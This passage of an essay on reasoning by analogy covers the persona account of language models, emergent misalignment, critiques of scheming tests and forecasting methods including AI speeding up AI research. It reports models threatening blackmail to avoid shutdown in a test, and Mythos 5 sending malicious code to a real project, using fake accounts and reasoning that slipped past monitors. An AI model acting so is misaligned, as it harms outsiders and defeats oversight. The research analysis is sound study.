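None of this shows what years of exposure do. Hou and colleagues tested people in one sitting, and they say that gradual, repeated exposure could still have an effect. Their participants had presumably been reading about AI that "thinks" and "learns" for years, and a few pages of plain wording were unlikely to undo that. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that collected more than 12,000 of Americans' own metaphors for AI over 12 months. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like, though they implied less competence, and the warmth and competence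 in people's metaphors predicted how much they trusted AI. Most of those people could also have been using chatbots that call themselves "I", so the study can't separate the effect of other people's wording from the effect of talking to chatbots.

### The case for treating a model as a character

Human-like words might describe AI systems usefully even if they persuade nobody. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that such words are useful, within limits. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people and much of it about people. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. In this way it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk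 to.

On this account, it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to David, though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network. The account also predicts that traits that go together in people will go together in the model, so training it to give a certain answer will also give the Assistant other traits of the sort of character who would say it. Developers should therefore ask what that character is like.

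The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions selected for the main test, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is probably the better guide to how common the effect was.

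The controls make this experiment persuasive. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The code was equally insecure with or without that request, so bad code alone can't explain the effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting. The inoculation prompts that reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's cheating experiment work on the same principle.

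Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger after this kind of training. The pattern had already responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. When the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened it, the misbehaviour increased or decreased. This is better support than a resemblance in behaviour, because it suggests that the model was reusing what it had learned about unpleasant characters.

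Still, the traits were only loosely connected. Most of the trained model's answers remained ordinary, and it kept refusing most harmful requests, which a thoroughly malicious person might have gladly granted. The characters are also not all human. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to name paperclips, a common obsession of dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments. Someone who considered only what a human would want to hide would not have predicted that.

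Models also make mistakes that no competent person would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, then apologised and said that it was. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model playing its character poorly, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This may well be true, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and unhuman behaviour counts as a bad performance, very little could count against it. The account is stronger where it predicts how a particular kind of training will change a model.

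Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide whether it got a probability problem or a request to help poison a city's water. The message broke off before giving the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model showed no such preference on average before its later training. So the Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced what the model wrote as the user, which is odd if the Assistant is only one character among many. Marks and colleagues also think that much longer training on tasks could produce goals that belong to no character.

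### Apes, bees and libraries

Sceptics draw their own comparison, with the work of several researchers who taught sign language to apes in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a word, but she could have been pointing out some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences. After studying the videotapes, he concluded that Nim was largely copying signs that his teachers had just made.

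Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, repeats these errors. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they complain that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and exaggerate their conclusions. Transformer cites an Anthropic test in which models threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the coverage left out that the researchers had been trying to produce blackmail and had closed off the alternatives one by one. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, replied that the test was meant to show people what the danger could look like. A test designed to produce blackmail can do that, but it can't show how often models would resort to blackmail in other situations.

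This criticism is also an argument from analogy, so it needs the same checks. The conclusion carried over from the ape research is that claims of scheming will shrink once researchers use proper controls. The causal relation is that people read too much into ambiguous behaviour when they expect a striking result and have nothing to compare it with. This happened in much of the ape research, and researchers who look for dangerous AI have similar expectations and similar rewards for a good story.

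There was only one Washoe, but a laboratory can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail, as Betley and colleagues did. This makes the error easier to avoid, but researchers still need to include the controls. The ape studies were also about what mental processes lay behind the signs, whereas malicious code sent by an AI agent can do damage whether or not the agent has anything like an intention.

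Research on honeybees provides a rival analogy. Karl von Frisch reported that bees tell one another where to find food by dancing, and in the 1960s sceptics objected that the bees might be following smells. Better-controlled experiments eventually supported von Frisch. Both the ape and bee analogies imply that controls are needed, but they lead to different predictions about how much of the original finding will survive, so researchers can choose between them only by running the controls. So far, the findings on emergent misalignment have held up more like those on the bee dance.

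In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more broadly that treating a language model as a mind affects how far people trust it and how scientists study it. For example, researchers give models exams designed for people. A person who passes a law exam can probably do other legal work, because in people those abilities tend to go together. A model may pass because it has seen very similar questions, and then fail at something any lawyer could do. This is a serious problem for the human comparison, since the persona account also depends on traits going together. Betley's experiment suggests that some moral traits do, at least loosely, but it gives no reason to expect the same of legal skills.

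As an alternative, Mitchell discusses the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library, which gives people access to what others have written. The library analogy explains how a model can supply both good advice and nonsense without assuming that it means either. It also implies that the model does nothing until someone consults it. That describes most chatbots in 2024 reasonably well, but not the agents that developers now leave to work unsupervised for hours.

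### "A model that says an act is harmful will avoid it"

If a job applicant says it is wrong to break into other people's computers, an employer will usually take this as some sign that the applicant won't do it. People may draw the same inference from an AI model's answers. An incident in July 2026 let researchers test whether that inference holds for AI models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real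 software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning described the people involved as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the incident for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue from each altered summary, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

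After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

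Predicting conduct from words assumes that what a person says reports their judgement, and that judging an act harmful gives them a reason not to do it. This is only partly true of people. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that the correlation between people's stated attitudes and their behaviour was rarely above 0.3. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students to another building to give a talk, which for some was about the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who had been told they were late. The subject of the talk made no significant difference.

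Anyone who expected Mythos 5 to act on its stated judgement because people do was overestimating how reliably people do so. The mistake resembles the one about parallel resistors, which came from a false belief about water. Someone with a more accurate view of human behaviour would have been better warned, since the students in a hurry and the AI model both had a task to finish.

The next check is whether the model makes any such judgement while it is acting. Often there was no sign that it did. When a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. The models may therefore have formed the judgement only when asked. Something similar may have happened with the hurried students, since Darley and Batson suspected that some of them never took in that the man might need help.

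Unlike a person, a model may have no record of what it said earlier, which could remove any link between its answers and its actions. Somebody who has just told a colleague that the target is a real person will remember saying so, and would have to contradict themselves to attack. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 in separate runs, so the run that attacked contained no record of the answer. A useful test would be to ask the question first and then let the same run continue, to see whether the model keeps to its answer. Another possible cause, suggested by Järviniemi and colleagues, is that training in good behaviour carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

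The obvious alternative is to compare a model's answers to a law book, which lists theft as a crime but doesn't stop its owner from stealing. If this analogy fits, changing what the model says about harm should not change its conduct, whereas if its answers are like a person's convictions, stronger evidence of harm should prevent at least some attacks. On this test, Mythos 5's answers looked like a law book, because evidence of harm alone had never stopped it, though it mostly stopped when its summary included an instruction to stop.

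Other models behaved differently in a larger test, which placed eight of them in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 held back, the reasons in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, as a person with convictions might. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have been less restrained than they looked. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

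Nobody has given human security testers the same exercise, so we don't know how much people would differ from the model. Probably very few would attack a stranger's project with 16 warnings in their notes, but they would also be risking prison. Some gap between words and conduct is unsurprising given what we know of people, but that knowledge would not have led anyone to expect a model to attack every time.

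The Institute's researchers make a human comparison of their own when they say Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", the psychologists' term for arguing towards a conclusion one wants. The model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one. Every one they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

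This evidence meets several of Summerfield's objections, since the researchers varied the information, counted the results and compared models. It supports the claim that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because training that rewards finished tasks could favour convenient arguments without producing anything like a wish. The bias is a practical problem with or without a motive. Developers often use automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. After a similar incident of its own involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

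## Procedures for checking an analogy, and whether they improve forecasts

Knowing how the Vietnam War went makes it easy to find fault with the comparison to Korea, but an analogy is much harder to judge before the outcome is known. Several researchers have designed procedures for judging analogies at that stage, which busy officials, investors or forecasters could follow without first resolving the disagreement between Bartha and Norton.

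### Neustadt and May's lists

Richard Neustadt, who had investigated the 1976 vaccination programme, and the historian Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on using history in government. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a method in which officials first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. In August 1990, for example, officials knew that Iraq had occupied Kuwait, but it was unclear whether Iraqi troops would go on into Saudi Arabia. Many people presumed that Hussein wanted to dominate the whole region, but they were relying on the comparison with Hitler to judge his aims.

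Officials turn only then to the analogies that people have been using. For each one, they list the likenesses and differences between then and now. This slows people down and makes it harder for them to rely on an analogy for facts about the present that nobody has established. Next, they trace how the issue arose by making a timeline and asking, as a reporter would, who did what, when and why. Finally, they test their presumptions. They can ask each other what odds they would give, or what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May call the second question "Alexander's question", after the adviser who put it to his colleagues in March 1976. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) recommends asking much the same question of people who compare Ukraine giving up territory with Munich.

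No one seems to have run a controlled test of the whole method. The lists of likenesses and differences are probably its weakest part, because they give no way to tell which differences matter. Bundy's memorandum on the French war was a careful list of differences, but most of them did not weaken Ball's argument.

*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports the closest experimental evidence, from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded. The organisers gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases. Over four years, the trained volunteers' forecasts of world events were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered several other habits, so the results don't show how much the advice about past cases contributed.

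### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, wanted forecasts to depend less on the expert's own opinion. In their procedure, experts read a description of a situation and list as many similar past cases as they can. They rate how similar each case is and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to derive the forecast, such as choosing the outcome matched to the most similar case. For example, an expert on a nurses' pay dispute might list three earlier strikes and rate their similarity at 8, 5 and 3 out of 10. If the strike rated 8 ended in arbitration, the administrator forecasts arbitration, even if the expert expects a different outcome.

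Green and Armstrong (2007) tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from innovations-report, gives the success rate of random guessing on such conflicts. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, adds a result for role-playing.

| Method | Forecasts that were right |
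|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |
| Role-playing the conflict | 62% |

The unaided experts did badly. In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found the experts hardly better. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 percent of the forecasts the experts felt sure of were right, compared with 41 percent of those they felt unsure of. The unsure group contained only 35 forecasts, so that gap could be chance.

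Structured analogies clearly improved accuracy, though the forecasts were still wrong more often than right. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret because Green and Armstrong could not assign people to have experience, and experts with several cases in mind may simply have known more about that kind of conflict. Conflicts with obvious precedents may also be easier to predict by any method. If this group was right 60 percent of the time, the other structured forecasts must have been right less than 46 percent of the time. All of these figures depend on the same eight conflicts, a small sample however many experts answered.

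The procedure asks for one overall rating of similarity, which Goodman thought meaningless, so its success is a little surprising. The experts probably supplied the missing context themselves. They knew which decision they were trying to predict, so they could give more weight to whatever affected it.

A later study, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2015), found a smaller benefit. Structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent over unaided judgement, while letting experts discuss their forecasts in groups improved it by 54.4 percent. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help. The two studies used different problems and measured accuracy differently, so it is hard to say which is the better guide, but the later one gives little reason to prefer structured analogies to ordinary discussion among experts.

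Role-playing did slightly better than even the best-prepared experts. Volunteers act out the conflict, each playing someone involved in it, and the researcher uses their decision as the forecast. This method needs no similar past case, so it is worth trying when nobody can think of one. But it only helps if the outcome depends on a few people whose positions others can understand, so it can't be used to forecast how a virus will behave.

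### Using the whole spread of past outcomes

Reference-class forecasting uses a class of past cases instead of searching for the best match. A forecaster chooses the class, finds out how widely the outcomes varied, and then decides where in that range the new case is likely to fall. Kahneman's team could have used this method for its writing project, which took eight years instead of the two its members had expected.

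The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works. In guidance for the British Department for Transport in 2004, he and a team of consultants used data on past projects to work out how much planners should add to their estimates. For railways, adding 40 percent gave an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57 percent gave a four-in-five chance. Planners of a second tram line in Edinburgh had raised their basic estimate from £255 million to £320 million to allow for surprises. Adding 40 percent to the basic estimate of £255 million gave a budget of £357 million, and adding 57 percent gave about £400 million.

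Edinburgh opened most of that route in 2014, as part of a tram line that cost £776 million, about twice its original budget. Any single project can be unlucky, but this one is a reminder that the range of past outcomes doesn't set an upper limit on future ones. Broader evidence is more encouraging. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with standard techniques on real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time most accurately.

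Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View*, combined a reference class with ratings of similarity. They had private-equity investors forecast the return on a current deal, then recall comparable past deals, rate how similar they were and write down what they had earned. A forecaster can combine such answers into a weighted average:

R = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

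Here rᵢ is the return on past deal i and sᵢ is its rated similarity to the new one. In an invented example, three deals with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 earned 10, 25 and 40 percent. The forecast is (8 + 15 + 8) / 1.6, or about 19 percent. An investor who had thought only of the most profitable deal might have expected 40 percent.

On average, the investors expected their current deal to earn about 50% more than the deals they had chosen for comparison, and many lowered their forecasts once they saw this. The deals were still under way, so this result doesn't show whether the lower forecasts were more accurate. The same paper's study of film revenues comes closer to testing accuracy, and its results also favoured using a weighted set of earlier films over a single comparison.

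### Practice at comparing cases

Other researchers have tried to improve people's use of analogies through teaching rather than a procedure. In the fortress experiments, most students failed to use a story they had just memorised. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, thought that people might store a lesson in a more usable form if they compared two examples of it while learning it. They taught novices negotiating strategies such as the contingent contract, in which two sides who disagree about the future let the payment depend on what happens. Some participants compared two cases that used the same strategy, and others studied the same cases separately. Those who compared the cases were markedly more likely to use the strategy in a new negotiation. In a further experiment, participants who got more help with the comparison used the strategy even more often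 when they negotiated face to face.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) supports this result. It pooled 57 experiments and found that comparing cases improved learning by about half a standard deviation relative to other ways of studying them. But the teachers had chosen cases that shared a principle, and the learners were solving problems, not predicting events. An official who compares Munich with Hitler's earlier occupation of the Rhineland may understand appeasement better and still apply the idea to a country it doesn't fit.

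### Who chooses the cases

All these procedures more or less accept the list of cases they are given, so a determined advocate can do the most damage by choosing which cases go on it. An administrator with a strict rule can't correct for an expert who lists only the strikes that ended in victory. Even an honest expert will tend to remember cases that look like the new one on the surface. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, a report for the US Defense Department, adds that people tend to remember recent and lurid events. It also warns that people exaggerate how predictable the future is once they have found a similar past event.

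People also tend to collect cases in which both the supposed cause and its effect occurred, and to forget the rest. Testing whether concessions lead to war requires four counts: how often war did and did not follow concessions, and how often it did and did not follow firmness, which might lead to war as well. The Defense Department report uses the figures below to illustrate a strong relationship, but the labels are invented.

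| | War followed | No war followed |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 36 | 8 |
| Firmness | 5 | 23 |

War followed 82 percent of the concessions and 18 percent of the firm responses, so concessions would look dangerous. If war had followed 23 of the 28 firm responses, that rate would also be 82 percent, and the 36 wars that followed concessions would not be evidence against making them. A person who remembers only Munich has one case from the top left of the table, which is not enough to compare the two rates.

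The simplest protection is to write down the rule for including cases before looking up how they ended. People who disagree about the forecast can also nominate cases separately and use both lists. If the forecast depends heavily on the list, as it does for a sudden leap in machine intelligence, it should be given as a range that covers both answers.

It is harder to know what to do when no past case is close. Experts asked for their best match will always name one, and giving it a rating can make a poor match look like data. Dividing the question often helps. In 1976, for example, officials could have forecast the spread of the swine flu virus separately from its severity. If even the parts have no precedent, a forecaster may do better to use the analogy only to suggest possibilities, and then look for an early sign that would distinguish between them.

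### "AI will speed up AI research as it sped up mathematics"

A prediction from late 2026 has to be judged in this way, because nobody yet knows how it will turn out. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he changed his mind about superintelligence, in large part because of what happened to mathematics. Earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

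In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that a wave of AI results had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In one day in October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week earlier.

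The conclusion that Patel carries over needs stating carefully, because "as it sped up mathematics" could mean either that AI will make AI research a good deal faster or that it will produce a jump on the same scale. In mathematics, AI solved 32 problems in six months, a rate of 64 a year, which is sixteen times the old record. An even broader version of the claim has already failed once. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly expected the medal to be one more benchmark. Patel's present claim is narrower, since it goes first from mathematics to AI research and only then to everything else.

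#### Why AI did so well in mathematics

The causal relation behind the claim is that AI improves very quickly at work where it can try many ideas and easily find out which succeeded. This seems to be true of mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a fully formal proof line by line, so both the model and its developers can learn from a reliable verdict. Patel adds that today's models are very persistent and know many neighbouring fields, which lets them find connections that specialists missed. Those connections would be of little use if nobody could tell which were good.

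Checking is less complete than this suggests. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a full Lean certificate, so the method does not depend on having one for every result. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a public website where AI agents sometimes produced valid proofs of wrongly translated questions.

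AI has not sped up all of mathematics, either. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel largely accepts this, and suggests that progress has leaned towards easily checked work such as finding counterexamples. He probably concedes too much about counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade among the top 300 problems in djbinder's list. The real limit is that people had already posed all of these problems.

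#### What matches in AI research

Much of this has a counterpart in AI research, where a problem might be to train a model to the same standard with less computing power. Researchers run an experiment instead of writing a proof, and check the result with a measured score instead of Lean. Patel argues that solving well-defined problems is worth even more here than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why a statement is true, whereas an AI company is usually content with a method that works. He gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A researcher friend of his thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because the ingredients were already in the literature.

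The missing counterpart may be judgement about which experiments are worth running. In mathematics, famous open problems provide a list of worthwhile targets. AI researchers usually know what they want to improve but must choose among many untested ways of doing it. Ord doubts whether AI can ask powerful questions, and that doubt may apply to this choice too.

That objection doesn't rest on a measured failure, and it matters less where experiments are cheap, because a company that can't tell which of two ideas is better can try both.

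#### Does the cost of experiments break the analogy?

Trying both is often expensive, because a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and its result may still be ambiguous. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the more a field relies on experiment instead of deduction, the harder it will be for AI to take over. The history of astronomy offers some support. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, the mathematician retells how astronomers came to put the sun at the centre of the solar system. Copernicus's version predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the theory it eventually replaced, so anyone judging the two by the accuracy of their predictions would have rejected the better idea.

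A short formula shows how much waiting for experiments could matter. Let a be the share of research time that AI can speed up, and k the factor by which it does so. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else 12 times faster. Then the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. Even if everything else took no time at all, the pace would only double. If waiting took up a tenth of the time instead, the same AI would make the whole process 5.7 times faster. Mathematicians spend almost no time waiting to learn whether an idea works, so they would get nearly the full speedup. In AI research, AI can also reduce the share of time spent waiting by designing smaller experiments or abandoning unpromising ones early.

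There is direct evidence of a speed-up as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that the group attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power was not the cause, METR says in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

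The figure is uncertain in both directions. The index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check, where the comparison with mathematics suggests gains would be largest, so progress on other work may be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. But the effect could grow as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treats those guesses as very weak evidence. Outsiders have particular trouble judging how soon experiments might slow progress, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months but said it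 had little confidence in that finding.

The differences weaken the analogy but don't invalidate it. Research that ends in an experiment can still speed up, and at Anthropic it apparently has. The narrower claim, that AI makes AI research a good deal faster, therefore no longer needs evidence from mathematics, but the claim of a jump as large as the one in mathematics still does. A doubling is far short of a sixteenfold rise, although the two numbers measure different things. A count of solved problems can jump when models become able to solve many old problems of similar difficulty, and that backlog can only be cleared once.

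#### A rival case, and what would decide

An analogy with computer chips suggests slower AI progress. For decades the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, but Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The added researchers kept progress steady instead of accelerating it. If AI research is similar, even a huge supply of artificial researchers might soon be working mainly to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

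Informed people still disagree about which future is more likely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50 percent. Both think the danger is large enough to need a plan, so the choice of analogy affects how quickly to prepare more than whether to prepare.

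Recent surprises favour the faster view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mentions forecasters who expected to wait until 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People remember these misses because they are striking, so somebody would have to collect the forecasts that proved too fast before drawing much from these examples.

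The doubled rate of improvement that METR measured fits both the mathematics analogy and the chip analogy, since early gains could precede either an explosion or a slowdown. Repeating the measurement would be more informative, as long as it also tracked how much work AI was doing and how fast computing power was growing. If companies use several times as much AI labour in 2027 and the rate stays at about twice the old one, the chip analogy will be the better guide. If the rate climbs to five or ten times the old one, and models also learn to choose which experiments are worth running, Patel will have been right to reason from mathematics.
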